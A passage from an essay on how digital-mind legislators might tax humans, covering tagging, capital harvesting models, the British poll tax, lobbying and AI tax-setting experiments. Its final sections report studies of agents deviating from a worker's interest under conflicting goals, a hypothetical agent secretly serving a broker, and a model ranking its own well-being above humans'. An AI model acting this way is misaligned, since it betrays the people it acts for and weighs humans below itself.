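Suppose a human and a digital mind each own shares that pay 60 a year. The digital mind also earns 30 a year above its running costs, while the human cannot find paid work and needs 20 for food and medicine. That leaves the human with 40 and the digital mind with 90. Legislators who wanted to equalise these amounts would transfer 25 from the digital mind to the human. They would do so even if humans were on average far richer than digital minds, because the wealth tax has already dealt with that difference.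 Among equally wealthy people, being biological indicates low earning power and high needs, so it justifies a subsidy.

The tag could still lead to a tax if humans hid much more wealth than digital minds did. Legislators might then tax every human to reach the wealth they could not see. But the tax would also fall on humans who had hidden nothing, just as the height tax takes money from some badly paid tall men and gives it to some well-paid short ones. A register of share ownership would reach the hidden wealth more accurately. Legislators might also use the tag to tax humans if they believed that digital minds gained more from each unit of money, but the case for that tax would rest on their belief about welfare rather than on the tag itself.

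Even a well-aimed tag harms the group that pays. In Mankiw and Weinzierl's results, tall men are less well off on average than short ones. Taking money from able people regardless of how much they earn makes them work more, and a government that cares only about total well-being favors this because their work produces more. If legislators could see that digital minds were much more productive than humans, the same reasoning might justify making digital minds work long hours to support humans who were happier than they were.

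Mankiw and Weinzierl discuss two principles that would rule out such taxes. One is horizontal equity, which holds that the tax system should treat equals equally. Suppose a woman has her brain scanned and shares her wealth equally with the emulation. Under a tag, the two would pay different taxes from that day on, although they had the same memories, character and assets. Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination would count against giving either one a lower moral status just because of what it runs on, but it would not forbid different payments if only one of them needed food. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, asks why society should give up large gains in well-being to preserve equal treatment within an arbitrarily defined group. The other is the libertarian principle that governments violate people's rights when they take property simply to redistribute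 it. That would rule out a subsidy for poor humans as well as a tax on rich ones.

### Harvesting someone else's capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model, the government taxes an AI entity that owns all the capital, rather than taxing humans. The government wants only to benefit humans and gives no weight to the AI. Each year the AI spends a fixed share of its resources on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that share. The government taxes part of the rest and gives the revenue to humans, who have no other income. The AI reinvests what remains.

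Suppose the AI starts the year with capital of 100 and has 120 at the end, after its own spending. A 4 percent tax gives humans 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 5 percent tax would give them 25 percent more in the first year, but the capital would grow about 1 percentage point more slowly. After about 21 years, humans would receive less each year than under the lower tax. If they value next year's well-being at 96 percent of this year's, they slightly prefer the 4 percent tax.

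The best rate in the model is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the human discount factor. Here *β* is 0.96, so the rate is 4 percent, however fast the capital grows and however much the AI spends on itself. This result depends on the assumption that a 1 percent rise in consumption is equally valuable at every level. If people are less willing to wait for future consumption, fast growth makes them want to take more now. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11 percent in the same example, which would give humans 13.2 in the first year and leave 106.8.

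In one of Korinek and Lockwood's interpretations, a few humans own the AI industry and already consume as much as they want, so taking money from them does almost no harm. Korinek and Lockwood do not assume that the AI's own welfare is worthless. The same reasoning could apply to very rich humans in a society of digital minds. Legislators who gave these humans full moral consideration might still place a welfare weight close to zero on their last million.

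The rate of 4 percent a year may not hold if digital legislators tax human-owned capital and give the humans no weight. The model's government taxes capital because it cannot tax what the AI spends on its own goals, and Korinek and Lockwood say that if it could, it should raise revenue that way. A government can tax the food, housing and medicine that humans buy, so the main reason for taxing capital does not apply to them.

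The yearly tax also makes sense only if the capital has to stay with its present owners, and a public fund could hold their shares just as well. The fund would look even better to legislators if humans did not reinvest. Suppose human-owned shares worth 100 grow to 120 in a year and the owners spend the whole gain. A 4 percent tax on the remaining 100 raises 4 and leaves 96, so the base shrinks every year. A public fund could pay out 4.8 from the same shares and still have 115.2 left. The best rate under Korinek and Lockwood's formula would still be 4 percent, because it does not depend on how much the owner reinvests. But the formula covers only how to tax an owner who keeps the capital, and in this case the government would do much better by owning the shares itself.

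The model's owner also spends a fixed share of its resources, while a human has to eat however much she owns. The woman whose shares are worth 1,200 and return 5 percent spends 20 a year on food and medicine, so without the tax she could save 40 a year. With a 4 percent tax on what she has left after these expenses, she ends the first year with about 1,190. Her wealth then falls a little faster each year because she cannot cut her spending in proportion, and it is gone after about 87 years. A patient legislature would charge her less than 4 percent so that she could keep paying.

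Even if all the other assumptions held, the rate would depend on how digital minds discount the future. Legislators who did not age, and who cared about next year 99.9 percent as much as this one, would take only 0.1 percent a year. But if they ran a thousand times faster than humans and discounted the future by 4 percent for each year they experienced, a calendar year would feel like a thousand years, and next year's revenue would be worth almost nothing to them. Under the same formula, they would take practically all human capital at once.

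## Do real legislators tax the least elastic bases, and would digital ones?

The third premise in the case against humans is that digital legislators want to raise revenue with the least waste. If human legislators wanted this too, we would expect governments to tax land and other fixed things heavily and to tax lightly whatever shrinks when taxed.

### Where governments get their money

Legislators mostly tax the more elastic bases. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which covers 38 mostly rich countries, property taxes brought in an average of 5.1 percent of tax revenue in 2023, or 1.7 percent of GDP. Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on work, brought in about half of tax revenue. Governments collect even less than 5.1 percent from land and buildings, because the OECD's *Tax on property* also counts taxes on net wealth,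 inheritances, gifts and financial transactions as property taxes. South Korea has the highest share, at 11.5 percent, followed by the United States at 11.3. Denmark has a long history of taxing land but gets only 3.9 percent. Estonia taxes land but not buildings, as Georgists recommend, and gets 0.5 percent.

Governments have not moved closer to Ramsey's advice either. Between 1965 and 2023, average tax revenue rose from 24.9 to 33.7 percent of GDP, while property taxes fell from 1.9 to 1.7 percent. The OECD reports that property tax revenues fell in 27 member countries in 2024. Excises, the special taxes on goods such as petrol, tobacco and alcohol, are fairly close to Ramsey's taxes on inelastic goods, but they fell from 7.0 to 3.8 percent of GDP. Value added taxes, which cover most goods at one rate or a few, rose from 0.7 to 6.8 percent.

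Korinek and Lockwood note that governments tax rents from fixed factors much less than the clear advice of optimal tax theory would suggest. They attribute this to the difficulty of identifying pure rents and to politics. They add that the potential gain from taxing these rents has been modest, since all capital together earns only about a third of output.

That explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Trammell and Patel attribute 5 percent of world income to natural resources. An 85 percent tax on that income alone would raise about 4 percent of GDP, more than twice what all property taxes raise now.

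### Why voters may prefer taxes they expect to avoid

*An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule* (Micheletto, Moore and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how voters think. It cites surveys by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva, who found that efficiency arguments play no role in Americans' views on income and estate taxes. Voters do care about what a tax will cost them personally, but in the paper's model they misjudge it. Each voter believes she is better than others at switching away from taxed goods, even though all voters in the model are identical.

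This mistake makes a tax on an elastic good look attractive. The voter expects other people to keep buying the good, so she overestimates the revenue. She also expects to buy less of it than they do, so she thinks they will pay most of the tax.

In the main example, one good has an elasticity of 0.6 and the other 2.5, but the voter thinks other people's elasticity for the second good is only 1.375. Solving the model's equations gives roughly these tax rates:

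| | Inelastic good | Elastic good |
|---|---|---|
| Voter with correct beliefs | 55% | 9% |
| Overconfident voter, first attempt | 27% | 44% |
| Overconfident voter, once the budget balances | 38% | 56% |

Under the 44 percent tax, the overconfident voter expects to cut her own purchases of the elastic good to 40 percent of their untaxed level and everyone else to cut theirs only to 60 percent, so she thinks she will pay about two thirds of an average share. But everyone cuts to 40 percent, so the two taxes raise 0.41 instead of the 0.50 the government needs. The voter then raises both rates without noticing her mistake.

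She knows throughout that the second good is more elastic. When little revenue is needed, the reversal happens whenever she thinks other people's elasticity for that good is below the average of the two true elasticities, here 1.55. If her overconfidence is more extreme, she may want to subsidise the inelastic good, or even prefer a wasteful tax to a lump-sum tax, because a lump-sum tax gives her no chance to outdo her neighbours. Micheletto and colleagues think this could help explain why people dislike taxes on inheritances and existing wealth, which also depend mostly on past decisions.

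The model shows that overconfidence could produce such taxes, but there is no direct evidence that it does. Psychologists have found that people often rate themselves above average, especially at easy tasks. Nobody has yet measured whether voters rate themselves above average at avoiding taxes, which Micheletto and colleagues suggest as the next step.

Digital voters might make the same mistake about moving. If every digital mind expected to find an unused machine in another city before the others did, they might all vote to tax local computing and leave human-owned land alone. However, a mind with a thousand identical copies would have trouble believing it could find one before all of them.

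A footnote to the model is more worrying for humans. If most voters really do have different tastes from everyone else, the same equations describe the taxes they would choose, even if nobody is mistaken. Digital minds do not buy food, so a digital majority would pay none of a tax on it and would set whatever rate raised the most revenue. For a good that only humans buy, with an elasticity of 2, that rate is 100 percent of the pre-tax price. For necessities with an elasticity below 1, revenue keeps rising with the rate, so the formula gives no upper limit.

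A majority like this departs from Ramsey's rule. Suppose the electricity that digital minds use has an elasticity of 0.2 and concert tickets, which only humans buy, have an elasticity of 2. Ramsey's rule would tax electricity at a much higher rate than tickets, but the digital majority would put the higher rate on tickets because its members don't buy them.

### The British poll tax

Britain's community charge, widely known as the poll tax, is the best modern test of something close to a lump-sum tax. Councils had taxed property since 1601, but Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the tax on homes and let each council charge every adult the same amount instead, starting in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990. People on very low incomes got a discount of up to 80 percent. Otherwise, an adult could legally reduce the bill only by moving to an area with a lower charge or leaving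 the country, so in theory the tax should have changed behaviour very little.

In practice, people refused to pay the British poll tax, as Smith recounts in *Lessons from the British Poll Tax Disaster*. By the end of the first year, English councils had collected only 90 percent of what they were owed. About 21 percent of those liable paid only after a summons, seven times as many as under the property tax, and the courts could not keep up. Others stayed off the register. The 1991 census recorded Britain's first fall in population since 1801, and most commentators thought people were hiding from the poll tax.

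Even without resistance, people are harder to track than houses. In the first year, 36 percent of register entries changed in rural areas and 55 percent in inner London. The cost of collecting local taxes in England rose from £200 million to £605 million, not counting court action. Recovering an unpaid bill often cost more than the bill, and councils pursued such cases mainly to deter others from not paying.

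People demonstrated across the country and rioted in central London. The government had estimated an average charge of £278 in England, but the actual average was £363. Support for the Conservatives collapsed, and in November 1990 the party replaced Thatcher with John Major. He called the tax "uncollectable" and announced a return to taxing property, which took effect in 1993.

Besley, Jensen and Persson (2014), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, followed 346 councils in England and Wales from 1980 to 2009. On average, 2.8 percent of the tax due went unpaid before the poll tax and between 10 and 15 percent during it. About 6.3 percent still went unpaid in the first two years of the property tax that replaced it. Nonpayment took longest to fall where the poll tax had met the most resistance, and stricter enforcement had less effect there.

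Higher bills were part of the cause of non-payment. Besley, Preston and Ridge (1993), in *Fiscal Anarchy in the U.K.*, found more non-payment where the charge was higher and less where councils enforced it harder. But non-payment still rose in 1991, when a cut brought the average bill per home back to about its level under the old property tax. They conclude that many people thought the tax was unfair and felt less obliged to pay, and that each refusal then made refusing less shameful for others. The difficulty of tracking people must also have mattered while the poll tax lasted, but it cannot easily explain why some councils had trouble collecting a property tax years later.

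Refusing to pay is therefore another response to a tax, and overcoming it takes resources. Suppose digital legislators charge each of 100 humans 40 a year. Ten refuse, and finding each of them and taking the money costs 60. The government collects the full 4,000 but spends 600 on the ten, or 15 percent of the revenue. A tax that looks free of waste can thus cost more than one that causes some distortion. In the two-base example, a uniform tax on humans and digital minds wasted about 5.5 percent of the revenue it raised, before any collection costs.

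Digital legislators could collect more easily than British councils did, for example by ordering brokers to deduct the charge from human accounts. They would also have less to fear from voters. Nearly half of British adults had not been directly liable for the old tax because they were not heads of household, so the new charge gave a very large number of people a grievance. Humans in a digital society would be too few to bring down a government. The lasting damage to compliance does carry over, since legislators who imposed a charge that humans thought unfair might have trouble collecting ordinary taxes from them for years.

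### What people think a fair tax is

Smith lists many mistakes ministers made when they introduced the poll tax, such as dropping a plan to phase it in over ten years. He thinks the tax might have survived these mistakes if the public had believed it was fair.

Ministers also defended the tax as fair, asking why a widow living alone should pay as much as four wage-earners in an identical house next door. They were appealing to horizontal equity, and they counted adults who used the same local services as equals. Opponents thought people with equal means should pay equal amounts, and objected to charging a rich man and his cleaner the same sum.

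Whether a surcharge on humans violates horizontal equity thus depends on which similarities count. It does if digital legislators compare people by wealth, because a human and a digital mind with the same shares should then pay the same tax, but not if they compare people by how easily they can leave. Special tax schemes for wealthy foreigners show that human governments sometimes compare people by mobility, though they rarely describe this as fairness.

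The government also argued that people should pay for the benefits they receive, which is why it chose the name "community charge". Later research by Bramley, Le Grand and Low, which Smith cites, found that richer people used more local services than poorer people. Services such as fire protection and refuse collection also go to households rather than individuals. On that evidence, the old property tax had matched benefits better than the poll tax.

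Matthew Weinzierl's "Revisiting the Classical View of Benefit-Based Taxation" (2018) studies an older version of the benefit principle, which goes back to Adam Smith. On this view, the state benefits people mainly by giving them the chance to earn an income under its protection, so people who earn more owe more. For people who live off their property, the equivalent benefit is having that property protected. Suppose courts and police cost 10 a year and protect all wealth equally well. If humans own 1.4 percent of the wealth, they would owe 0.14. Digital minds would owe the rest, plus the cost of any power lines and network connections that only they use. This would justify taxing humans, but not at a higher rate than anyone else, unless their property cost more to protect.

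In his comment on Korinek and Lockwood, Weinzierl argues that taxes also help legitimize the political and economic system. Most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return to capital. He thinks the legitimacy gained from these taxes may far outweigh the efficiency lost, and would matter even more once AI had made a few owners extremely rich.

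This argument could count against humans. If most digital minds earned little more than their running costs while humans lived well without working, digital workers might accept the system only if it taxed owners heavily. But they would object equally to a digital mind that lived on its shares. Concern for legitimacy would therefore justify high taxes on large fortunes, whoever owned them, but not taxes on poor humans.

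Surveys also suggest that people reject the reasoning behind many tags. In "The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation" (2014), Weinzierl reported that most of the Americans he surveyed rejected tax policies that maximise total well-being. They preferred policies based at least partly on equal sacrifice, the idea that each taxpayer should give up the same amount of well-being. Equal sacrifice gives little reason for a height tax, because a tall man and a short man who earn the same income with the same effort make the same sacrifice when they pay the same tax.

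Many governments do use some tags, such as tax relief for people who are old, blind or disabled, and these mostly help groups that people regard as needy. This pattern would favour a subsidy for poor humans over a tax on all humans. But the electorate in this scenario is not human, unlike the survey respondents and the voters who accepted these reliefs.

### Efficient taxes without efficient intentions

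Politics might still lead to efficient taxes even if no legislator or voter wanted them, as the economist Gary Becker argued in "A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence" (1983). In his model, groups spend time and money pressing for lower taxes or larger subsidies, and each group spends more when it has more to gain.

Suppose the government wants to raise 10 by taxing either landowners or owners of computing. The land tax would cost landowners 10, but the computing tax would cost owners of computing 12 because it also causes a deadweight loss of 2. Owners of computing would therefore pay up to 12 to stop their tax, while landowners would pay only up to 10. If both groups lobby equally well, the tax on computing meets more resistance, and the legislature is more likely to tax land. Becker concluded that competition between groups favours taxes and subsidies with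 low deadweight losses.

Some of the record fits. The OECD notes that after the mid-1980s most member countries substantially cut their income tax rates and often made up the revenue by removing special reliefs. Lower rates on a broader base generally cause less waste. The end of the poll tax also fits if we count the costs of evasion and collection as part of its waste.

Low land taxes fit the model only if landowners lobby more effectively than other groups, which is quite likely. Homeowners are numerous, and a new land tax lowers the value of their property as soon as it is announced. The people who benefit from lower taxes on other things each gain a little every year, and many may not notice. In the example, landowners need to be only a little over 20 percent more effective than owners of computing to outweigh the difference between 10 and 12.

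Becker's model also predicts that small groups often do well at the expense of large ones. Suppose legislators raise taxes on 100 humans by a total of 900 and cut taxes on 900 digital minds by the same total. Each human loses 9 and each digital mind gains 1, so each human has nine times as much at stake. A small group can also more easily stop its members from leaving the lobbying to others. This is how farmers in many rich countries keep subsidies that cost each taxpayer very little.

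Humans could not rely on this advantage. If the 900 digital minds were copies of three originals, they might organise at least as well as the humans, and they could lobby faster than any human could follow. Human owners could hire digital lobbyists, but only while they could afford them. Becker's argument therefore makes the third premise more plausible without assuming that legislators care about efficiency. It also means that the outcome depends on lobbying power as well as elasticity.

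### AI systems that set taxes

Researchers have already let AI systems set taxes in simulated economies. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues first described in 2020. In its main experiments, a few simulated workers with different skills collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A separate AI system set income tax rates for seven brackets and adjusted them as it learned how the workers responded. Its goal was to maximise equality multiplied by total output. It scored 16 percent higher than a tax based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to taxation. The workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax years.

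More recent experiments use language models. In "LLM Economist" (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulated up to a hundred workers, with personalities based on American census data. A language model proposed tax rates for the income brackets in American federal law and revised them based on the results. The resulting rates gave the workers more total welfare than Saez's formula did. Letting the workers vote improved the results further and made this the closest of these experiments to a legislature. TaxAgent, another 2025 system, used a language model to balance equality against output. Its designers report that it did better than both Saez's formula and the American income tax.

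These systems might remove one obstacle to applying Ramsey's rule. Human legislators may avoid complicated optimal taxes partly because they cannot work them out, whereas digital legislators could quickly test thousands of tax schedules. But we cannot infer from the experiments what digital legislators would want, because the researchers chose every objective, and each one included equality or the workers' welfare. The simulated taxpayers also all represented humans, and no planner could gain by shifting taxes from its own kind of mind to another.

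*Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studied AI systems that make decisions for taxpayers instead of setting taxes. In 4,500 runs, five language models chose how much a simulated worker should work under different tax schedules. Each option listed weekly hours, income after tax, unmet needs, fatigue and a score. Models told to serve the worker faithfully picked the highest-scoring option every time. When the instructions included a conflicting goal, Claude still mostly picked the highest-scoring option, GLM usually chose less work, GPT-mini usually chose more, and Qwen sometimes chose less and sometimes more.

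Measured elasticities can mislead legislators when digital agents act for taxpayers. If a human's agent secretly serves a broker as well, it might leave her shares where they are after a tax increase even though she would be better off moving them. Legislators would see a low elasticity and conclude that the tax had changed nothing important. Zhang and colleagues show that two groups of taxpayers can respond identically to a tax while the response affects their welfare differently, because the government cannot see how their agents make decisions.

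The models also did much worse when they had to work out the goal. They agreed closely when they were shown the score, much less when they had only its formula, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying facts. A digital legislator sincerely trying to minimise waste could therefore choose the wrong taxes. However, these were small laboratory tasks, and later systems may be far better at them.

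### How language models weigh humans and AI systems

A few studies look more directly at whose interests language models favour. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate the weight each model gave each outcome. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of certain humans.

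If digital legislators held such preferences and acted on them when setting taxes, the effect could be large. In the earlier calculation with welfare weights, legislators who valued a human's money half as much as a digital mind's taxed humans at 74 percent. But the study made the model choose between two outcomes, and its answers had no consequences. Most people would also rank their own well-being above a stranger's, and many still vote for taxes that help strangers.

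Walter Laurito and colleagues found a different kind of favouritism in "AI–AI Bias" (2025). They showed language models pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers or films, one written by a human and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. This might matter in a legislature where humans and digital minds each wrote their own petitions, but humans could avoid the problem by having a language model write theirs. The models were judging text, and nothing in the task indicated that their choice would make any human poorer.
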